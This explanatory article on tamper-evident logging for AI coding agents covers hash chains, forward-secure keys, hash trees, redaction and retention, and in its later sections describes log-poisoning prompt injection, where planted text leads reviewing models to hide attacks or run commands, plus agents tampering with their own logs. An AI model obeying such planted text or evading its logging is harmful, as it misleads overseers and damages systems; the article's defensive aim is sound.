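Suppose the laptop sends a hash at 09:20:00 and an intruder takes control at 09:20:40. Any change to the entries before 09:20:00 will conflict with the stored hash. But the intruder can still rewrite the entries from the 40 seconds before the break-in, because the next hash isn't sent until 09:21:00. That hash and later ones will match the intruder's version, so they can't be used to check whether it is true. If Dana knows only that the break-in happened between nine and ten o'clock, she should rely only on the entries covered by the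 nine o'clock hash.

If the intruder deletes the entire log, Dana can use the stored hash to prove that the log existed, but not to recover its entries. Sending the entries themselves is therefore better whenever the connection allows it.

Signing each record doesn't protect the log from an intruder who has the signing key. AEGIS, the gateway built by Yuan and colleagues, signs every record with a key that belongs to the agent and links the records in a SHA-256 chain. Altering a record without the key invalidates its signature, but an intruder who gets the key can alter the record, sign it again and rebuild the chain. Yuan and colleagues assume that nobody has taken over the gateway, and their main text doesn't describe keeping a copy of the latest hash outside it.

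### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey's solution is to make sure that the key an intruder finds is useless for forging older entries. This property is called forward security. Slightly simplified, their method works like this:

1. The laptop and a trusted machine agree on a secret key, A_1, before the log begins.
2. When the laptop writes record j, it computes the next hash in the chain. It then uses the current key, A_j, to compute an authentication code for that hash, which nobody can produce without the key.
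3. The laptop hashes the key to get the next one, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and permanently erases A_j.
4. Later, the trusted machine starts from its copy of A_1, works out all the keys again and checks every code.

An intruder who arrives after the fourth record finds only A_5. Changing the second record would require A_2, and nobody can run the hash function backwards from A_5 to get it. The intruder can delete the third and fourth records but can't replace them without A_3 and A_4.

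The log would then stop after the second record. To make this noticeable, Schneier and Kelsey have the laptop write a special closing record when a log ends normally. An intruder can't add one at an earlier point without the old key. A crash would also leave a log without a closing record, so a missing one is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering.

An intruder who takes control in the brief interval between the laptop writing an entry and erasing the key can still change that entry.

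Changing keys are most useful when a machine is often offline. If Dana's agent works for three hours on a train without a connection, the laptop can't send its hash every 60 seconds, and an intruder could rewrite all three hours of entries. Changing keys protect each entry as soon as the laptop erases the key used for that entry. Schneier and Kelsey considered similar cases, such as electronic wallets that contact a bank only occasionally.

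This protection depends on the agent never having the current key. If the agent and the logging program share an account, the agent may be able to read the key from the program's memory or files when the log begins, and could then forge every later entry. The logging program therefore needs its own account, even on a laptop that nobody has broken into.

The trusted machine knows A_1 and could forge the whole log, so it also has to be trustworthy. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) showed how to separate creating a log from verifying it. A company could then let customers check its log without giving them the power to write entries.

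Machines can also protect one another's logs. In an extension that Schneier and Kelsey describe, each machine records the latest hash from another machine's log in its own log. If the web shop had two developers, an intruder who rewrote the log on Dana's laptop would also have to rewrite the log on her colleague's laptop to hide the change.

### Checking one entry among millions

To prove that a particular record belongs to a hash chain, a company has to supply every later hash up to one that the reviewer already trusts, which is slow for a large log. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated that proving one randomly chosen event was in a chain of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data. Their design, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needed about 3 kilobytes.

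For a log of four records, the software hashes each record. It then combines the hashes of records 1 and 2 into one hash, and those of records 3 and 4 into another. Finally, it combines these two hashes into one, called the root, which it signs and publishes.

To prove that record 2 is in the log, the company gives an auditor the record, the hash of record 1 and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor hashes record 2, combines the result with each of the other hashes in turn and checks that the final hash matches the root. Doubling the size of the log adds one level to the tree, so 80 million records need only 27 levels.

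The tree also helps if the company that runs the log is dishonest. The company could show Dana a history with the blocked attempt to print the settings file and show a customer one without it. Each version would be consistent on its own. Crosby and Wallach therefore require the company to prove, on request, that a later root contains the same past as an earlier one. The people who add entries pass the roots they receive to auditors, and at least one auditor has to be honest. If nobody checks the roots, the company can change the log without being caught.

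The software can also label some entries as they arrive, and each branch of the tree then shows whether any entry below it is labelled. If the web shop labelled every refusal "blocked", a reviewer could ask for all the blocked attempts and get a proof that none was missing from the list. The proof would cover only refusals that reached the log with the right label.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, while the 13 million events Elastic collected in two months average about 2.5 a second. The web shop logs only 431 calls a week, so it doesn't need a tree, because a computer can check a year's chain almost instantly.

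### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined these methods in a system for AI agents, which they described in September 2026. Each record has eight parts:

- what the model proposed
- which rules checked it, and their version
- who approved it
- what actually ran
- what changed as a result
- which documents and earlier outputs the agent had used
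- which versions of the software were running
- which other agent, if any, had delegated the task

The researchers deliberately left out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because its form varies between models.

The software writes each record in a strict format, so that the same data always produces the same bytes. Otherwise, two programs could write the same JSON record with its fields in a different order, the hashes would differ, and a reviewer might wrongly suspect tampering. The software links the records in a hash chain, arranges every 100 of them in a tree, and links each tree's root to the previous root. It then publishes the linked root on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

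The researchers tested this on artificial logs of 10,000 events. They tampered with each log at ten positions, including the last two entries, and added the protections one at a time. They also tested forks, where someone keeps two versions of a log that start with the same entries.

| Tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With chain and tree | With blockchain too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
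| Deleted entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forked log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms, but the hash chain missed a change at one of the ten positions, the final entry, because there is no later hash to check it against. The tree detected this change because it already contained the final entry's hash. That works only if the intruder hasn't also rebuilt the tree, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting that the end of a log is missing requires a copy on another machine.

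The test behind these percentages mainly confirms that the software does what its design implies, because whether a hash matches isn't a matter of chance. The percentages don't estimate how often the system would catch a real intruder.

The full system would not noticeably slow down an agent. It took a median of 48 microseconds per event. The paper describes all 48 as added time, but plain logging alone took 20, so the increase was about 27. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the software had to finish a tree and prepare a blockchain transaction, though it could do this in the background. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event.

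The researchers also searched both logs for one rule decision. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the new system's fields returned only the correct one. This result supports keeping well-organised records but has little to do with tampering, since a log with the same fields and no hashes would have given the same result.

### Does the blockchain add anything?

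The blockchain helped only with forked logs. It worked because anyone could compare a log with the single public copy of each root. An independent custodian, such as the shop's accountant or a timestamping service, could provide the same check by storing each root and showing the same one to everyone who asked. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test their system against any such alternative.

With a public blockchain, nobody has to trust a custodian. Suppose the web shop's agent passes a task to a supplier's agent, and the two companies later disagree about who authorised a harmful command. If they never agreed on a custodian, each may distrust the one the other chose. Neither company can alter a root published on the blockchain or claim a different date for it, and the root remains available if one of them goes out of business.

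The companies would still have to agree on some things in advance, such as which blockchain account belongs to the web shop, because a reviewer can't learn that from the blockchain itself. The blockchain contains only hashes, so the web shop could lose or withhold the log entries. It could also delay publishing a root, and nobody would notice unless they were checking for it.

Cost is a weak objection to publishing the roots. The researchers measured 100 transactions on a test network and estimated that publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network, or about $6,900 on the main Ethereum network. At the lower price, publishing a separate hash for each of the web shop's 431 weekly calls would cost about a dollar a week.

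A custodian is still the better choice for the web shop, because a custodian who keeps a full copy of the entries can replace any that an intruder deletes, which a hash on a blockchain can't do. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves say that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for two companies that already agree on an auditor.

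### Entries that are false or were never written

None of these methods can prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. An intruder who controls the laptop can record that a rule blocked a command that actually ran, and the false entry will get a valid hash like any other. An ordinary fault can also produce a false entry with a valid hash, such as when a hook records "allow" for a call that the developer then rejects.

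These methods also can't prove that the log contains every command. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses their recorder leaves nothing to hash. They suggest that a later version could run the gateway on protected hardware that lets outsiders verify which program it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass or switch off, but they don't claim that it would guarantee a complete log.

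A company can still detect some omissions. It can number the entries, so that if the collector receives 417, 418 and 421, the gap shows that two are missing. It can also have the logging program send a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, even when the agent is idle. If the heartbeats stop while the laptop is still in use, something has gone wrong with the logging. A second log, such as the server's, can reveal commands that the laptop never recorded.

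| What happened | Gap in the numbers? | Missing heartbeat? | Visible in the server's log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network lost an entry on its way to the collector | Yes | No | If the command reached the server |
| Somebody stopped the logging program | Perhaps not | Yes | If the command reached the server |
| An intruder removed a command before it got a number | No | No | If the command reached the server |
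| The agent deleted a local file through a program that no hook covers | No | No | No |

Elastic's version of the heartbeat check needs no extra messages. The warning sign is a machine that stays active but stops sending events. Elastic also recommends comparing the log with an inventory from osquery, a tool that reports what is installed on each computer, to find machines that have the agent but send no events.

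Elastic's machines averaged about 200 events a day, counting weekends, so a ten-minute gap in the log would be unremarkable. A full working day without events would be worth a call to the developer if they had been using the agent, though the cause may well be innocent, such as an editor that needs restarting.

On Linux, Elastic's hook also checks the logging script each time it runs. The command Elastic distributes contains a compressed copy of the script and its SHA-256 hash. If the installed script is missing or its hash doesn't match, the command installs the correct version before continuing. Elastic designed this to deliver updates, but it would also undo any change an agent made to the script. It wouldn't help if someone prevented the hook from running.

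An intruder who knows about the heartbeat could leave it running and suppress only selected entries. To detect this, the web shop could schedule a harmless command at random times, send it through the same hook as the agent's commands and check that an entry reaches the collector. A missing entry would indicate either suppression or a fault in the hook. The test commands should look like the agent's ordinary work, because an intruder who recognised them would let their entries through.

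## What risks does keeping the log create?

Hashes and write-once storage stop people from secretly changing a log, but not from reading it. A thief who copied the web shop's log would get any passwords in the commands and a detailed record of Dana's working days. The log also contains text that strangers wrote, and that text can mislead a language model that reads the log.

### Credentials in recorded commands

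*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) searched the records of 45 coding sessions from one developer's computer and found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 records, spread over 16 sessions. Of these, 628 were tool-call arguments, 654 were the agent's messages and 44 were the developer's prompts. The 208 most reliable matches came from only five distinct tokens.

Another developer's records might look different. The *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) covers 230,935 sessions, and only 0.46% of them had a credential pasted into a prompt. That count excludes secrets in commands and in the agent's replies, where Khan and K S found nearly all the secrets in their study.

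A log that includes the output of commands will collect even more credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Debugging messages accounted for 73.5% of the weaknesses it found, because agent software gives the model whatever a program prints.

### One command before and after redaction

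The usual remedy is redaction, in which software replaces secrets before it stores an entry. Most redaction software looks for patterns, such as a provider's fixed prefix or the word "password" followed by an equals sign. Suppose the web shop's agent issues this command, which restarts the shop and then opens its orders database:

```
curl -H "Authorization: Bearer EXAMPLE-TOKEN" https://shop.example/restart && mysql -u shop -pbluebird7 orders
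```

After redaction, the log might contain this:

```
curl -H "Authorization: Bearer [REDACTED]" https://shop.example/restart && mysql -u shop -pbluebird7 orders
```

The software identified the token from the words before it and removed it, but left the database password, `bluebird7`, which only the `-p` in front marks as a password. A rule that removed anything attached to `-p` would catch the password, but it would also remove the port numbers from `docker run -p8080:80`, which an investigator might need to see what the agent had opened to the network.

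Scanners can also miss keys in unusual shell syntax. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a debugging command that listed the programs running on a computer. One program's command line contained an Azure key as a fallback in case a setting was empty. Scanners that look for a simple assignment can easily miss a key in that position.

Better patterns do help. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested a repaired set of rules, which removed all 14 types of planted credential and left all 9 harmless lookalikes alone. But the test covered only chosen types, and an earlier measurement had to be withdrawn because of a fault in the test data. The result gives little indication of whether the rules would remove passwords like `bluebird7`.

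Even successful redaction can remove useful information. If the web shop had two tokens, Dana couldn't tell from `[REDACTED]` which one the agent had used. Replacing the token with a fingerprint, such as `[token 7d3e91]`, would solve this, because she could still search for the fingerprint.

Redacting file paths can remove the most important detail from the log entry for a blocked attempt. Agent Wall's *Audit Logging* lists paths to sensitive locations among the values the product redacts, but its sample entry for a refused read shows such a path in full. If the web shop's log contained only `cat [REDACTED]`, a reviewer would know a rule had blocked a read, but not whether the agent had tried to open the shop's settings or Dana's private login key.

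### Why hashing doesn't protect a password

A hash hides a token well because the token is long and random. A token of 40 random hexadecimal characters has about 10^48 possible values, far too many to try. A password that a person chose is much easier to guess. A thief with the log could hash every entry in a list of common passwords and look for a match. At a million guesses a second, testing ten million passwords would take ten seconds, and testing all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take a hundredth of a second.

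Shortening the hash to six characters, as in `7d3e91`, would barely help. If the thief tested ten million wrong passwords against it, fewer than one on average would match by chance, so the list of candidates would still be very short.

Adding a random value called a salt before hashing stops the thief from using a table of hashes prepared in advance. But if the log contains the salt, the thief can include it in each guess. A secret key stored elsewhere gives better protection, because the thief can't check guesses without it. The choice between a salt and a key also matters for file paths, which Khan and K S replace with salted hashes, because a path such as `/srv/shop/.env` is easy to guess.

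The web shop should replace each password in the log with a plain placeholder that contains no hash. Dana won't be able to tell whether two commands used the same password, but she will rarely need to know.

The software has to redact secrets before it writes an entry and adds it to a hash chain, because removing a secret afterwards would change the entry's hash and look like tampering. Khan and K S filter records before storing them, and they found no credentials when they searched the stored log. But their prototype also leaves out the text of commands, so this result doesn't show that pattern matching caught every secret. This omission also means that a reviewer couldn't see what a refused command would have done.

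Secrets also need to be removed from copies of an entry. Each of Elastic's entries holds the main fields and, separately, the original data from Cursor's hook, so a rule that cleaned only the `command` field could leave the password there. If Dana finds a working credential anywhere in the log, she should replace it as well as clean the log, because somebody may already have read it.

### A record of how people work

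Even a log with no passwords shows when Dana starts work, how often she uses the agent and which files she opens. It may also contain other people's personal data. If she asks the agent to find a customer's missing order, for example, the command may include the customer's email address.

Elastic logs metadata but not content, so its log holds command lines and file paths but no prompts, file contents or replies. It compares this log to records of the domain names that computers look up, which are useful in aggregate but sensitive for any one person. Before installing the hooks across the company, it published an internal page explaining what it would collect, who could search it and why. Elastic reports that staff asked about unusual cases and that nobody objected to the idea itself.

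Elastic also hid the log's fields from its general security roles, leaving full access to the small team that runs the system. As a result, a security analyst outside that team can't look up an agent's commands during an incident without asking for help. The web shop could allow emergency access and record each use, so somebody could later check whether Dana's colleagues had a good reason to look.

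These limits reduce surveillance but do not rule it out, because one of Elastic's dashboards shows activity by user. Keeping a copy of Cursor's original data also risks collecting too much. Elastic values the copy because it captures new fields as soon as Cursor adds them, but one of those fields might contain something the company never meant to record.

### The case for recording prompts and tool outputs

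Leaving content out of the log protects staff but makes some attacks hard to explain. Elastic acknowledges that its log doesn't show intent, and that an agent misled by planted text could be spotted only by its actions. In the case Chen and colleagues describe, those actions looked like ordinary tool calls.

Suppose Dana asks the agent why customers can't pay, and the agent reads a bug report and then tries to print the settings file. If the log records only commands, a reviewer sees a blocked attempt that could have several causes. If the log also records Dana's prompt, the reviewer can see that looking at the settings was a reasonable step. If it includes the text of the bug report as well, the reviewer can check whether the report contained an instruction to open the file.

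The same content makes a leak of the log more dangerous. In the sessions that Khan and K S searched, prompts and the agent's messages made up 53% of the records with credential-like strings, so adding them to a log of tool arguments would have more than doubled the number of such records. The bug report might also contain a customer's name and address.

Companies that use Claude Code choose how much content its traces record. By default, the traces omit prompts, the details of tool inputs and the content that tools handle, and each has a separate setting to turn it on. Project files can't turn on the collection of content, so opening somebody else's repository won't start exporting a developer's prompts. Even with all three settings on, a tool call that ends in an error leaves no output in the trace, so a reviewer would lack the error text for some of the failed commands that most need explaining.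 A company should therefore check what its collector receives before telling staff what it records.

For the web shop, recording prompts and outputs seems worthwhile when the agent both reads text from outside the company and holds the token. The shop should store them separately from the commands, let fewer people read them, and delete them sooner. For a task that uses only the company's own files, a list of the files the agent read may be enough.

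### When a language model reads a stranger's text

Outsiders choose part of what a log contains. When a stranger sends a request to a web shop's server, the server records the program name and page address that the stranger put in the request. This text enters the log even if the server refuses the request, since a good log records refusals too.

A language model may mistake an instruction hidden in a log field for one of its own, because it receives both as text. A person can usually recognise the hidden instruction as part of the evidence. The danger is greatest where a company uses a model to review its logs, as OpenAI does for Codex's alerts.

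Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured the effect on a small model, GPT-4o mini. They created artificial security logs, added misleading text to the malicious entries and asked the model to classify each one, summarise it or recommend a response. They tried four kinds of text against four levels of defence, with 120 malicious entries in each test.

| Defence | Average success of the misleading text |
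|---|---|
| None | 26.6% |
| Labelling the fields as untrusted data | 17.3% |
| Labelling and removing suspicious phrases | 13.2% |
| Labelling and restricting the model to fixed answers | 11.8% |

These averages combine very different results. Without defences, one kind of text spoiled 96% of the summaries, mostly by leading the model to omit the attack or play it down. The model almost never called these entries harmless outright, so software that looked for that verdict would have missed nearly every failure. Another kind of text, a blunt order to ignore previous instructions, never changed a classification. A company that tested its reviewer only with blunt orders would therefore overestimate how well it resists manipulation.

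The consequences are worse if the model can also run commands. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) asked eight models to investigate faults in cloud logs, some of which contained planted commands. The test software intercepted the commands before they could do damage. When told they could fix problems, the models issued the planted command in from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). When told only to investigate and report, seven of the eight issued it in fewer than 2% of trials, but Llama still issued it in 30%.

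Sonnet scored zero, but in 19.4% of trials it issued some other command that the test counted as dangerous, even though it often noted that the log looked suspicious. Llama also issued dangerous commands for 44% of the harmless logs, so an agent that treats old repair notes as instructions can cause trouble without any attacker.

Both experiments used artificial attacks, and newer models may resist them better, but the problem also exists outside experiments. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* showed in 2025 that text planted in three types of log could make models report a false source address. If that happened at the web shop, a summary could hide 198.51.100.77, the address that linked the stranger's calls. In slides for the Black Hat Asia security conference, Nakajima (2026) reports that people have already aimed such text at AI-based analysis. According to PointGuard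 AI's *OpenClaw Log Poisoning Enables Indirect Prompt Injection Risk*, the assistant OpenClaw previously logged some values from incoming connections without filtering them. Its developers have since released a version that cleans and shortens them.

### Defences for an automated reader

The software that prepares entries for a model should separate what the service recorded from what the sender chose:

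```json
{
  "recorded_by_server": {"time":"2026-10-08T03:12:07Z","token_fp":"7d3e91","source_address":"198.51.100.77","status":403},
  "chosen_by_sender": {"client":"curl/8.9","path":"/accounts"}
}
```

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends limiting the length of the sender's text, neutralising special characters, marking where the text begins and ends, and telling the model to treat it as data. Shortening the text can remove evidence, so the full entry should stay in the log for a person to read. Labels can't be the only defence, because attacks still had an average success rate of 17.3% when Pandey and Bhujang tested labels alone.

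Scanning for hostile text is not a reliable substitute. In Shah's test, Microsoft's filter detected one of 32 texts planted in a log and Google's detected none, although both detected the same texts outside a log.

Restricting what the model can do is more reliable. If it can read the log but has no token and can't run commands or delete entries, planted text can still corrupt its report but can't make it restart the shop. The drawback is a slower response, because such a model can't cut off a five-minute intrusion. The web shop could use simple software to revoke the token when someone uses a honeytoken, without interpreting any of the stranger's text.

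A person should approve a model's advice before the company acts on it. Closing an alert needs as much care as running a command, because a misled model is likely to recommend doing nothing. Pandey and Bhujang suggest making the model cite the fields that support any conclusion that an event is harmless. Dana could then check those fields in the original entries, though this takes time and she may grow careless after many routine approvals.

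### How long to keep the log

Keeping logs longer lets investigators look further back but gives a thief more to steal. A year's log exposes about twelve times as many commands as a month's. It may also include old passwords that redaction missed and nobody has changed.

Very short retention periods can make it impossible to trace activity from one session to another. In the records of Khan and K S, when one session read a file that another had changed, the median gap was 8.8 days. A company that deleted content after a week would have lost the earlier session's content in more than half of these cases.

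The web shop can keep different parts of an entry for different lengths of time. The table shows one possible schedule, applied to the earlier example in which a token was misused on day 11 and the misuse was discovered on day 45.

| Part of the record | Kept for | Still there on day 45? | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, token fingerprint, address, operation and decision | 1 year | Yes | When and how the agent worked |
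| Full command | 90 days | Yes | File names, personal data and any missed passwords |
| Prompts and tool outputs | 30 days | No | Conversations and the contents of files |

If PCI DSS applies, the entries it covers must be kept for at least a year. The software can delete a command without breaking the hash chain if the chain contains only a salted hash of the command and the text is stored separately. It should use a different random salt for each command and delete the salt along with the text. Otherwise, someone who stole the log could recover common commands by hashing guesses and comparing the results, as attackers do with passwords.

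On day 45, Dana could still find the stranger's calls and compare them with the agent's commands. But if a planted instruction had made the agent reveal the token, the text of that instruction would already have been deleted. So as soon as she suspects a leak, she should suspend deletion for every session that used the token.
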